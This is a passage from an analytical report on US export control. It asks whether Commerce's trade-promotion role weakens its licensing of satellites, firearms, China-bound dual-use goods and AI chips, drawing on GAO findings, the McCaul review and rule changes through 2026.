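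In the telecommunications crash, the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled plans for a large network. The loss of American customers could have lowered the American share if they mostly bought from American manufacturers, though a drop in orders worldwide would not have done so by itself. Europe and China were also building up their own space industries for reasons unrelated to American licensing.

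Surveys of companies are one way to estimate the cost directly. In 2007 the Air Force Research Laboratory, with help from BIS, reported on a survey of 274 space companies. The 202 that responded attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to problems with ITAR licenses. According to Hoffner, this was about 1% of the American space industry's revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. A larger BIS survey in 2014 estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion from export controls between 2009 and 2012.

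These numbers are companies' own estimates of lost sales, and the companies wanted looser rules. BIS also stood to benefit, by gaining authority over the satellites, but the Air Force, which led the first survey, did not. An industry association estimated a higher loss of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. Averaged per year, that is more than three times the annual loss in the 2007 survey.

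European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no parts under State's control, and buyers could launch them from China. The Space Review counted more than six orders that Chinese operators had placed with European and Israeli companies since 1999, and none for satellites under American export rules. The main manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product by 2013, and State found that the company's best-selling model had contained controlled American parts all along.

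State's rules probably reduced American companies' foreign sales, especially in China. But the industry recovered under the same rules, which does not fit the claim that they caused it to lose its lead.

### Most satellites return to Commerce

The Obama administration wanted to return satellites to Commerce as part of a wider reform that included a plan for a single export control agency. Officials at Commerce, State and Defense all supported the transfer, so it is hard to call it a victory for the export promoters. The defense authorization law for 2013 allowed the transfer, and new rules took effect in November 2014.

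Congress insisted on one condition: no American content could go to China, even inside a foreign-made satellite. The ban applied "regardless of significance," explained Kevin Wolf, then the assistant secretary in charge of export controls at Commerce, in 2016. BIS created a special category on its own list to keep the ban in force.

Here the satellite case comes closest to separating the effect of the department in charge from the effect of the law. State licensed launches in China in the early 1990s. Commerce could license them in 1997, with a presidential waiver, but not in 2015. Congress and the president decided whether satellites could be launched in China, the question that had caused the scandal, and either department could administer the decision. Hoffner thinks the ban also explains why the 2014 change had little effect on the market, since the customers who most wanted ITAR-free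 satellites had wanted them for China.

The choice of department may have mattered more for speed. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), a government spokesperson said that Commerce should be able to decide on a satellite license in less than half the time State needed. This forecast assumed that Congress would not require notification of the sales, so at least some of the time saved would have come from changing the law.

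## Firearms, moved to Commerce in 2020

On March 9, 2020, the Commerce Department took over export licensing for most American firearms from the State Department. Commerce was already helping gun makers find foreign buyers, so the same department now both promoted and controlled firearm exports.

### What moved, and why

The transfer covered nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms up to .50 caliber, and most of their parts and ammunition. State kept fully automatic weapons, silencers and some large magazines. Commerce had already licensed long-barreled shotguns for decades.

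The State Department had been reviewing its Munitions List since 2011, under President Obama. It wanted to keep on the list only weapons that are military by nature and other items that give American forces or intelligence agencies a critical advantage. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020), the department reasoned that ordinary shops sell many of these guns and that its staff should concentrate on more sensitive arms. It also wanted exporters to "compete more successfully in the global marketplace," so State, like Commerce, had commercial aims.

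Gun makers had pushed for the change, and Bloomberg reported that the manufacturer Sig Sauer used its connections to a Trump administration official to help the industry win it. Like Hughes with its satellites, the industry evidently believed the choice of department mattered. Jeff Abramson of the Arms Control Association (2020), which opposed the transfer, accused Trump of putting gun makers' profits ahead of global security.

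The move changed what exporters had to do, as GAO found when it compared the two departments' rules:

| | State, before March 2020 | Commerce, March 2020 to May 2024 and since September 2025 | Commerce, May 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and fees | Yes | No | No |
| Purchase order | Required | Only on request | Required for many countries |
| Foreign users per license | One | Several allowed | Several allowed |
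| Usual length of license | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Review by other departments | No | State and Defense | State and Defense |

The departments differ on registration because the arms export statute requires it for items on State's list and the law behind Commerce's controls does not. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have kept the purchase order requirement. In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), BIS defended doing without it as more efficient and flexible. So two departments under the same president, within days of each other, asked for different evidence about the same guns. That difference was at least partly the president's choice, because the administration had moved the guns partly to lighten the rules.

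Many members of the public objected that Commerce had the wrong mission for controlling firearms exports. BIS answered that other departments would still review its licenses, and State promised to review every firearms application that Commerce received.

BIS's answer was partly right. The Defense Department had declined to review firearms applications while State ran the system, but it started reviewing them after the transfer. State did not fully keep its promise. In 2020 its nonproliferation bureau told Commerce not to send it certain types of firearms application for 47 countries. Seven of those countries, including Mexico, were on the 2023 list of countries that State's human rights bureau wanted to examine more closely. Officials in the other State bureaus told GAO they had not known about these waivers. In a couple of other cases, a bureau that would have recommended denial missed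 the deadline, and Commerce approved the exports.

The State Department, which critics of the transfer wanted in charge, was responsible for these lapses. It might have been more careful if it had still made the final decision.

### Trade officers who also inspected buyers

The gun industry's main trade fair is the Shooting, Hunting and Outdoor Trade Show (SHOT Show), in Las Vegas every January. Commerce began giving the show's foreign visitors special treatment in 2014, when State still licensed most gun exports. Riley reported for Bloomberg that Commerce steered more than 3,200 foreign buyers to the show in 2023. Officers of the International Trade Administration (ITA) recruit these buyers abroad. For a fee, they will also introduce an American company to up to five potential partners in a country, such as firearms distributors. Brice, Smith and colleagues (2023), in Bloomberg Businessweek,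 described government employees who had in effect become sales representatives for the industry.

Commerce was already promoting firearms exports before it took over licensing from State, so returning licensing to State would not end the promotion. The criticism of Commerce depends on whether promotion affected control. GAO found some evidence that it did in the end-use checks, which are inspections of foreign buyers before or after a shipment.

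BIS prefers to use its own officers for these checks. It had only 11 such posts abroad in October 2024, and they did not cover 26 of the 36 countries that the State Department had classed as high risk for gun diversion. BIS sometimes borrowed ITA officers, who carried out 14 firearms checks in 10 countries in fiscal years 2021–2023, about 5% of the total. In 11 of the 14, the officer was also the SHOT Show recruiter for that country. In two, the officer registered the buyers as delegates to the show while completing the checks on them.

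This is a plain conflict of interest, because officers whose performance goals included promoting exports were judging whether customers for those exports could be trusted. There were only fourteen checks, but most took place before BIS had decided on the license, when a bad report could still have stopped the sale. GAO's evidence shows that the officers had conflicting duties, but not that they let a dangerous buyer through.

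BIS acknowledged the arrangement openly in 2020. When critics said that it had no enforcement staff in Latin America or Africa, it named Commerce's trade officers among the people it could call on.

Commerce conceded to GAO that ITA officers who inspect buyers may have conflicting duties. It denied that BIS officers have the same problem when they help with trade events, but it agreed to write rules for both. ITA officials said they screen requests for promotion on human rights grounds and have turned some down. In August 2024 they said the agency had no plans to take part in firearms shows for the foreseeable future. Commerce can take these steps without giving up export control.

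The lack of inspectors is harder to excuse. BIS officials said in 2018 that they expected more work after the transfer and knew about gun trafficking in Latin America. Commerce did not ask Congress to fund more posts until its 2025 budget request. State used embassy staff for its own checks, so it already had people in these countries.

Commerce's firearms checks found problems less often than State's, which also looks bad for Commerce but may partly reflect where and when each agency checked. State's 376 checks in fiscal years 2017–2019 were favorable 73% of the time, while Commerce's 310 checks in 2021–2023 were favorable 92% of the time. State did more of its checks in Africa, where buyers failed most often, and it usually inspected before approving a license, while Commerce did most of its checks after shipment.

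### Approvals and exports after the move

License approvals rose 30% over historical averages in the first 16 months after the transfer, according to congressional estimates in Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Slam Biden for ‘Lackluster Oversight’ of Gun Exports* (2023). In a letter quoted in Vote Smart's *Warren, Castro, Torres, Goldman Call on Commerce Department to Address Troubling Increase*, four Democratic lawmakers report roughly the same increase in the *value* of approved assault weapon exports.

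If the figure refers to value, it is a poor measure of how many guns left the country. State generally limited a license to the amount on the purchase order. Commerce usually did not ask for a purchase order, so a company could get approval for far more than it would sell. State approved $7.2 billion in firearms licenses in fiscal years 2017–2019, and Commerce approved $12.2 billion in 2021–2023. Exports of nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms were about $1 billion in each period, although the license totals also cover other items, such as parts.

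State approved 82% of its applications in the earlier period, and Commerce approved 94% in the later one. GAO warns against comparing the two rates directly. State's applications included machine guns and silencers, while Commerce's included the shotguns and gunsights it had always handled. The critics would expect Commerce to approve a larger share, but the difference in products could also explain the 12-point gap.

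Export values are a better measure because GAO used the same customs categories for both periods. Adjusted for inflation, exports rose 7%, from $960 million in 2017–2019 to $1.03 billion in 2021–2023. Exports to the 36 high-risk countries rose 60%, from $63 million to $101 million. Sales to resellers there rose 72%, and resellers are among the buyers most likely to let guns reach criminals.

The overall increase is modest. The increase in sales to high-risk countries is better evidence for the charge, since a stricter department would have been most likely to refuse those sales. Sales to Pakistan, Guatemala and Panama together rose by about $35 million, nearly as much as the net increase for the whole group. Sales to Paraguay fell from about $10 million to almost nothing.

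Other events also affected the trade in these years, including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and Brazil's decision to loosen its gun laws in 2019. American gun exports to Brazil, which is not on the high-risk list, then more than tripled.

### The pause and the stricter rule

Democratic lawmakers criticized Commerce's oversight in September 2023, and Bloomberg published an investigation of the department's support for SHOT Show on October 19. Eight days later, Commerce stopped issuing new export licenses for most gun sales to nongovernment buyers. It exempted Ukraine, Israel and about 40 countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls. The pause was to last 90 days, and the department would also review its support for SHOT Show, according to Bloomberg's *US Freezes Gun Exports, Reviews Its Backing of Firearm Industry* (2023).

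The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for changing the license requirements in *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024). It had found several cases in which criminals or other unauthorized users obtained lawfully exported guns. In the best-known case, a gun exported to Peru under a Commerce license was used to kill an Ecuadorian presidential candidate in 2023.

BIS also cited figures from Central America, where police in four countries recovered and traced about 27,000 guns between 2015 and 2019. Nearly 20% of them had left the United States lawfully, all before the transfer, when State licensed most firearm exports. State's system had therefore not prevented diversion either.

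Under the new rule, which took effect in May 2024, BIS presumed denial of license applications for sales to nongovernment buyers in 36 countries that State had listed as high-risk. The rule also shortened licenses from four years to one, required more documents, and revoked about 1,300 existing licenses with an estimated $975 million of unused value. Exporters had used only 11% of the value of these licenses on average, so the lost sales were probably much less than $975 million.

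The industry's trade association, NSSF (2024), said the rule would hurt many firearm businesses and urged exporters to tell BIS and their members of Congress about lost sales and jobs.

The 2024 rule is strong evidence that a trade department can be strict with exporters. BIS restricted an organized industry that the rest of the department was promoting, and its one-year licenses were shorter than State's had been.

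A weaker version of the charge still holds. A department with no ties to exporters might have acted sooner. BIS acted more than three and a half years after the transfer, after criticism in Congress and the press, and it relied on State's analysis of the risks. State officials had also alerted Commerce to suspicious patterns, such as 43 resellers or distributors of expensive guns in Guatemala, where more than half the population is poor. But State had the right to object to these licenses all along, and it had waived part of its own review.

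### The 2025 reversal

BIS rescinded almost all of the 2024 rule on September 30, 2025, under President Trump. It dropped the high-risk list and the presumption of denial, restored four-year licenses and abolished a working group that State had led. It also ended a requirement that predated the 2024 rule, to notify Congress of certain semiautomatic exports. It kept new product codes that make semiautomatic guns easier to track.

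The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) that the 2024 rule had treated guns more strictly than more sensitive military goods. It said reviewing each application was enough, since BIS and the other departments could still oppose a dangerous sale.

It also cited manufacturers' estimates that the rule would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Commenters put the loss from the presumption of denial at only about $40 million a year, and BIS acknowledged that it had no specific figures of its own for that loss. Most of the larger estimate must therefore come from other parts of the rule, such as the shorter licenses.

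Some commenters had complained that the 2024 rule conflicted with Commerce's mission to facilitate commerce. In 2020, BIS had answered doubts about its mission by putting national security first. This time it agreed that the burden on exporters had been too great for the security benefit. This is about the closest BIS comes to accepting its critics' description of it, although the Export Control Reform Act would require any department to consider the economic cost.

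BIS wrote both rules under the same statute, only 17 months apart. The main change between them was the president, and BIS said it was restoring the controls of the first Trump administration. State might have defended its high-risk list more firmly if it had run the licensing, but it also answered to the president.

### Suppressors follow in 2026

In July 2026 the State Department removed suppressors for nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms from the Munitions List, effective November 20, leaving Commerce to regulate their export. Suppressors designed for fully automatic weapons stayed on the list.

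In 2020 the State Department kept control of all suppressors because they hide where a shot came from, which makes it harder for an enemy to fire back. The State Department (2026) later concluded that most suppressors no longer offered a critical military advantage. It cited their growing civilian use, the many foreign manufacturers and the hearing damage they can prevent. It added that American companies would gain access to foreign markets.

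The Bureau of Industry and Security called the suppressor transfer a "deregulatory action" in *Department of Commerce Streamlines Export Controls for Sound Suppressors* (2026). NSSF welcomed it as the completion of the 2020 transfer, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Applauds Trump Administration for Streamlining Suppressor Exports* (2026). The stakes are fairly small, since the Commerce Department (2026) expects only about 200 more license applications a year. Exporting suppressors made only for shotguns to NATO members and nine other countries will not require a license on regional stability grounds, but other suppressors will face broader controls.

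Trump was president both when State kept suppressors on its list and when it removed them. Between those decisions, in April 2025, he ordered State to limit the list to the "most sensitive and sophisticated technologies." State carried out the order and defended the result partly on commercial grounds, although it was giving up its own authority and had no export promotion bureau like Commerce's to satisfy.

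## The China licensing record and the charge of leniency

Most dual-use goods have never moved between departments, so nobody can compare how two offices license them, as people can with satellites and firearms. On China, critics of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead cite its licensing statistics, especially how rarely it refuses an application.

### The McCaul review

The best-known collection of these statistics is Michael McCaul's December 2023 review of BIS. McCaul had promised a 90-day review more than a year earlier, before becoming chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and had already made many of the same criticisms, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The committee's Republican staff wrote the review using licensing data, testimony, press reports and interviews with current and former officials, most of them unnamed.

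| Measure in the McCaul review | Figure |
|---|---|
| Items on Commerce's control list that went to China without a license, 2020 | Nearly 98% |
| Applications to export software and technology to China that BIS denied, 2020 | 2% |
| Applications to export listed items to China that BIS approved, 2021 | Nearly 90% |
| Approved requests to transfer technology controlled for national security, as of August 2021 | Over 95% |
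| Applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List that BIS denied, January–March 2022 | 8% |

The staff wrote that licensing officials "cannot see themselves as the voice of business," an instruction that implies some of them do. In the conclusion, the staff made the accusation directly, writing that BIS "too often puts economic and commercial considerations of single companies before national security."

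The review relies on people who had worked with BIS officials for its account of their attitudes. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS temporarily in 2019, thought its officials saw it more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said BIS had struggled to reconcile its mission with the department's promotion of exports, especially over China. These are informed opinions, like Theodore Thau's in the 1980s. The review offers the statistics as evidence that these attitudes affected decisions.

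### Why a high approval rate need not mean leniency

Exporters choose which sales to submit to BIS. The bureau publishes its licensing policy for each company on the Entity List, and an application can take months, so a firm has little reason to apply for a license it expects BIS to refuse. Kendler (2023) made this point to Congress in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, while she was in charge of licensing at BIS.

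Suppose American companies could make 100 sales to China. They drop 60 because they expect a refusal, and another 30 need no license. They apply for licenses for the remaining 10, and BIS approves 9. The approval rate is 90%, but the controls have stopped 61 of the 100 sales. If companies instead drop only 5 sales and 85 need no license, BIS could again approve 9 of 10 applications. The approval rate would still be 90%, but the controls would have stopped only 6 sales.

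The approval rate does not distinguish these two systems. It could even rise after BIS becomes stricter, if exporters learn what to expect and stop submitting hopeless applications. Applications for China fell 26% between 2021 and 2022, which fits Kendler's account, but a drop in demand would have had the same effect, and there is no public count of abandoned sales.

A low approval rate can mislead too. Companies applied to sell about 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 880,000, or about 26%, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). That rate is far lower than the ones McCaul complained about, but few of his allies would call it strict. Approval also doesn't mean the chips were exported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips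 for China* (2026) reports that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped."

The State Department's arms export office, which critics of Commerce usually consider stricter, also denies few applications. In fiscal year 2021 it denied 0.7% and approved 81%, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). BIS denied 1.7% of its applications worldwide that year and approved 86%, according to a table in *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* (2023). BIS had the higher rate of both denials and approvals, so these figures don't show which agency is stricter. They also reveal little about China, because the law has largely barred arms sales there since 1989 and State's applicants are selling to other countries.

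### Denied and returned applications

BIS can also return an application without a decision, usually because it is incomplete or the sale needs no license. Counting these returns lowers the approval rate considerably. CSET found that BIS approved an average of 92% of the China applications it decided in fiscal years 2018–2022, but only 73% of all the China applications it reviewed. These averages imply that BIS denied about 6% of all China applications and returned about 21%. Worldwide, it denied 1% to 2% of applications a year and returned 12% to 15%.

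The approval rate for licenses to supply the telecommunications company Huawei, one of McCaul's examples, depends heavily on whether returned applications are counted. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 applications, denied 2 and returned 48, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). It approved 98% of the applications it decided, or 69% of the total including those it returned.

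It is unclear whether returned applications should count when calculating the approval rate. An exporter whose application is returned has no license, so leaving returns out makes BIS look more permissive than it was. But Nikakhtar told Congress that officials had sometimes returned an application to avoid a dispute between agencies, and that some exporters then went ahead with the sale because BIS had not forbidden it. In those cases a return worked more like an approval. BIS does not publish how many such returns there were.

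The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Entity List figures with totals for a longer period. From 2018 to 2023, BIS and the other agencies reviewed 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese parties and approved 2,641, or 67%, according to its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). The approved applications were worth $335 billion, only 38% of the total value, while those denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion.

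The dollar figures are weak evidence for either side. McCaul objected that BIS had approved more than $23 billion in licenses for listed Chinese companies in three months, but a license's value is the exporter's estimate of what it might sell over four years, and many exporters sell much less. A 2020 rule also extended the license requirement for Huawei to many foreign-made goods, so the totals came to include items such as office furniture and exercise equipment. In CSET's figures, the value of denied China applications rose more than 400-fold between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and the same rule probably explains much of that increase.

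The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) adds that a listed company may be only an intermediary in a sale and that officials often attach conditions to a license. These are fair points about the totals, but they do not show that any particular approval was wise.

BIS also points to the time it spends on China applications. In 2022 it took about 90 days on average to process one, compared with 43 days for other applications, according to Kendler. The gap suggests closer scrutiny, but a staff shortage can also slow processing. Khalid reports that in the US-China Business Council's survey, 82% of the companies with delayed China licenses said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. In such cases the American company loses the sale, and China may still get the product.

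*BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, reviewed 76 of the 17,801 China applications that BIS approved in fiscal years 2018–2022 and found no approvals that broke the rules. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, or about 500 licenses. The larger limitation is that the audit did not evaluate the rules themselves. For items controlled for national security, those rules included a general policy of approving sales to civilian users in China, so an official could follow them and still approve nearly everything.

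### Exports that needed no license

The 98% figure counts exports that went ahead, so it is not skewed by exporters choosing what to apply for. It shows that licensing officers reviewed very little of the trade in listed items. Many of these items need a license only for certain countries or uses, and others qualify for an exception. The figure does not separate sensitive items from harmless ones, so it does not show how much BIS should have stopped.

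Some important products were not on the control list. BIS describes most unlisted items as low technology, but McCaul's staff pointed out that the graphics processors used for AI needed no license for China until October 2022. Lam Research, which makes advanced chipmaking machines, told investors in 2020 that it needed no licenses to sell in China. These examples are more worrying than the approval rates because no official had to consider whether the sales were safe.

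It is less clear that Commerce's position caused the gaps. Nikakhtar blames many of them on government-wide reforms from about 2009 to 2016. President Obama wanted those reforms, and Defense and State supported at least the part that moved satellites. Another department might have written narrower exceptions, but it would also have been working for Obama.

Commerce has more independent power when it classifies products, which often settles whether they need a license. The Cox Committee complained about this in 1999, and officials told McCaul's staff that BIS still routinely ignored other agencies' advice on classification and that those agencies had no way to appeal. Moving classification to another department could therefore change results even if the law stayed the same. Nobody has published a count of the classifications that Defense or State opposed.

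### How often Defense agreed

BIS officials usually answer the charge by saying that they do not decide alone. When McCaul asked about the Entity List approvals in February 2023, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, replied that licensing was a joint process with Defense, State and Energy, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that favors restricting trade with China. In written testimony, Estevez denied that the approvals were loopholes in the controls, Shepardson reported for Reuters. BIS said that all the licenses from early 2022 had gone through the joint process, but that does not mean Defense agreed to them.

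There is no public figure for how often Defense recommended approval. The closest substitute is McCaul's data on the Operating Committee, which settles disagreements between the departments. It covers all countries:

| Fiscal year | Applications sent to the committee | Decided without consensus | Of these, approved | Decided against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 18 |
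| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 19 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 23 |

Even if all these disputes had been about China, they would have involved only about 7% of a typical year's China applications, so Defense let the great majority of approvals pass without formally disputing them.

The staff drew a harsher conclusion. They suspected that Commerce was overriding the other agencies, because the chair, a Commerce official, had sided with a minority of the agencies in more than 10% of the decisions made without consensus. There were 60 such cases over three years, which shows that it sometimes mattered who chaired the committee. But the review does not record how many of the 60 were approvals, and some may have been refusals of sales that most agencies wanted to approve. The chair approved 62% of all the applications decided without consensus, so refusals were common when the agencies disagreed.

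However, an agency that did not object to a sale may still have disagreed with it. The staff argued that the short time for appeals discouraged objections to complicated sales, and a reviewer who expected to lose might not have objected. Counting recommendations to deny could also overstate disagreement, since some were really requests for information.

The review describes one disputed license on which the security agencies were divided. The buyer was on the Entity List for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense both argued for the sale because the product had nothing to do with the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but the license was approved. State might have refused it if it had been in charge, but Defense apparently would not have.

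Defense also accepted one of the looser parts of the October 2022 chip controls. To keep foreign talent, BIS let companies share the newly controlled chip technology with Chinese employees in the United States without a license. The inspector general warned that the technology could leak to China, but Defense, State and Energy had all cleared the decision.

McCaul's complaint about the memory chipmaker YMTC is more specific to Commerce. In 2021 he asked for the company to be added to the Entity List, and BIS added it near the end of 2022. Only the Commerce chair can call a vote on a new listing, so the other departments could not force one, but there is no sign here that they were trying to. When McCaul raised YMTC with Secretary of State Antony Blinken at a 2021 hearing, Blinken appeared not to know of the company.

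### The missing "foundational" technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) required officials to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress had considered letting the committee that screens foreign investment review American companies' joint ventures abroad. It dropped that idea and put the duty to control these technologies in ECRA instead, so lawmakers who had wanted tighter screening felt that BIS owed them results.

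As of December 2023, McCaul's staff counted "zero" controls on foundational technologies, which they took to mean older products that BIS had removed from its control list and might need to put back. BIS asked for public comments on foundational technologies in 2020. In 2022 it stopped classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational", saying the two were hard to tell apart. It began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies", after the part of ECRA that covers them. Kendler testified that BIS had identified 46 of these, including software for designing advanced chips and several marine toxins.

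The two sides were therefore counting different things. BIS's total of 46 is not enough to rebut the complaint, because it does not show how many, if any, were older products. But the count of zero also leaves out controls that BIS imposed by other means. Elsewhere the staff gave chipmaking machinery as an example of foundational technology, and BIS restricted sales of some of the most advanced machinery to China in October 2022.

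The staff made a better case that BIS moved too slowly. BIS controlled 45 of the 46 technologies jointly with other countries, and nearly all of the emerging ones went through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes Russia and acts only by consensus. Reaching consensus usually takes years, and by then the technology may no longer be emerging. BIS replied that controls work better when other suppliers adopt them too. ECRA also states this as policy, so another department would have felt some of the same pressure to wait.

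A department devoted to exports would have the most reason to hesitate over controlling older products, because companies already sell them in large quantities. In the review's most pointed example, BIS removed controls on the sale of certain chipmaking tools to China in 2015, a year before Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker called China's semiconductor policy a threat to the global industry. The decision looks like poor judgment in hindsight. But to show that it came from Commerce's interest in exports, the staff would have needed evidence that Defense or State opposed it, and they gave none.

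### Former officials disagree

People who ran export control at Commerce have drawn different conclusions from this record. Nikakhtar considers the low denial rates alarming, arguing that only the most sensitive exports need a license in the first place. Cordell Hull, who was acting head of BIS in 2019–2020, gives the bureau more credit. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hull (2023) described BIS as leading the government's shift toward tighter controls on China, including the listing of Huawei and the rules that cut off its supply of foreign-made chips. Hull thought security should always take priority in close cases, but also that BIS usually listed companies only after they had done something wrong.

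They led the same bureau under the same president in quick succession, so their disagreement is a reason not to treat either account as the consensus of insiders. Wolf offered a third view in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, saying that the agencies were doing "great work" but had far too little money for it. More money would also suit the exporters Wolf had represented, who want faster decisions.

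In 2026 the new leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took up the critics' charge, accusing the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" license applications in the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. They said the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, while they had granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. At the Biden administration's average pace, BIS would have granted almost 400 in that time.

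This is a political attack on a predecessor, and BIS did not disclose how many applications it had received or refused. Part of the drop may reflect the suspension of licensing in early 2025 that Transport Topics described. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain without a change of policy. Commerce ran the system in both periods, so its trade-promotion mission cannot have made the many approvals under Biden inevitable.

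### The records that would settle the question

The most useful record would list each department's first recommendation on every China application, before any bargaining, along with the product's sensitivity, the conditions and the final decision. The charge would have strong support if Commerce often approved sales that Defense or State had recommended denying, and much less if the departments mostly agreed. The same record for product classifications and proposed Entity List additions would cover decisions that licensing statistics omit. It would also help to know why BIS returned each application and whether the exporter then shipped the goods.

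Most of this should already be in government files, but little of it is public. ECRA keeps individual applications confidential, although BIS must give them to the heads of the relevant congressional committees on request. The McCaul review reports long delays in getting them. In July 2024 the House committee's Republican staff said they had received more licensing data than BIS had released, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

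BIS's annual reports are not much help. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, they must cover processing times and approvals for certain restricted parties. The report for fiscal year 2025 omits even the total numbers of approvals and denials. A 2025 law requires another annual report to Congress on some license applications. One trade lawyer expects this requirement to make exporters more cautious about applying, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025). If so, the approval rate could rise again without BIS becoming more lenient.

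Congress could avoid most of the confidentiality problem by publishing only totals. For example, the number of China licenses that BIS approved after Defense recommended denial would not reveal any company's business.

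## AI chip policy in the same department under Biden and Trump

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both left dual-use export control at the Commerce Department, but their policies on selling AI chips to China differed sharply. This suggests that the department's trade promotion work does not determine how strict its controls are, since chip policy would then have changed little from one president to the next.

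### The controls from October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, and it planned to refuse most applications. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits. BIS extended the controls to those chips a year later, and Nvidia responded with a weaker one, the H20. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips going to most of the world. BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would drop the rule, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

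The White House set the direction of chip policy under Biden. Three weeks before the first controls, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Commerce then wrote rules that reduced American companies' sales in one of their largest markets, while it was still promoting exports. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits its Advocacy Center with $73.4 billion in deals over what appear to be Biden's first 21 months, which ended just as Commerce introduced the chip controls.

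Critics can fairly complain that Nvidia had a year to sell the slower chips legally. To blame Commerce's trade mission for this, they would need evidence that another department wanted lower limits in 2022.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

| Date | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell H20 chips to China | The government, in a notice to Nvidia |
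| July 2025 | H20 sales can resume | Nvidia, then several senior officials |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD will pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who credited Trump |
| December 2025 | Nvidia can sell China the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | Trump |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider H200 applications case by case | BIS, in a published rule |

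In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China." The government said the license requirement would last "for the indefinite future," according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). About three months later, Nvidia announced it would apply to resume sales. Howard Lutnick was Commerce Secretary throughout, so a change of department or secretary can't explain the change in policy.

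Bessent said in July that the government had used the H20 control as a bargaining tool in trade talks with China in May and June. After the June talks, the United States agreed to lift some export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths.

This is hard to reconcile with what Bessent told Senator Chris Van Hollen in June. Asked about plans to give China more access to advanced chips, he replied that the administration had "done just the opposite," and cited the control on the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). By August he was describing the same chip as "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" and saying its sale raised no national security concerns (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he also suggested the 15% payment could be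 a model for other industries.

The Treasury does not have Commerce's export promotion mission, yet its Secretary defended the H20 sales as firmly as Lutnick did. This doesn't show what the Defense Department would have done, but if the government gave up the control as part of a trade bargain, any department would have had to carry it out.

BIS's rule on affiliates followed a similar course. In September 2025, with one day's notice, BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on certain restricted lists. It suspended the rule about a month later, after talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Timura and Toussaint note that the rule fell hardest on small and medium exporters, which had to investigate who owned their customers. BIS's decision to impose this burden shows that it does not exist to please exporters.

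### Who decided to sell the H200

Trump announced the H200 decision himself on December 8, 2025. Fortune (2025) said it reflected his close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. If that is right, Nvidia did not need a friendly Commerce Department, and moving export control elsewhere would not have reduced the company's influence.

BIS put the policy into effect five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. An exporter seeking this treatment has to certify, among other things, that:

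- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them
- total shipments of the chip to China will be no more than half of shipments to American customers
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export

The laboratory can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The BIS rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. The danger of the chips themselves does not easily explain this difference.

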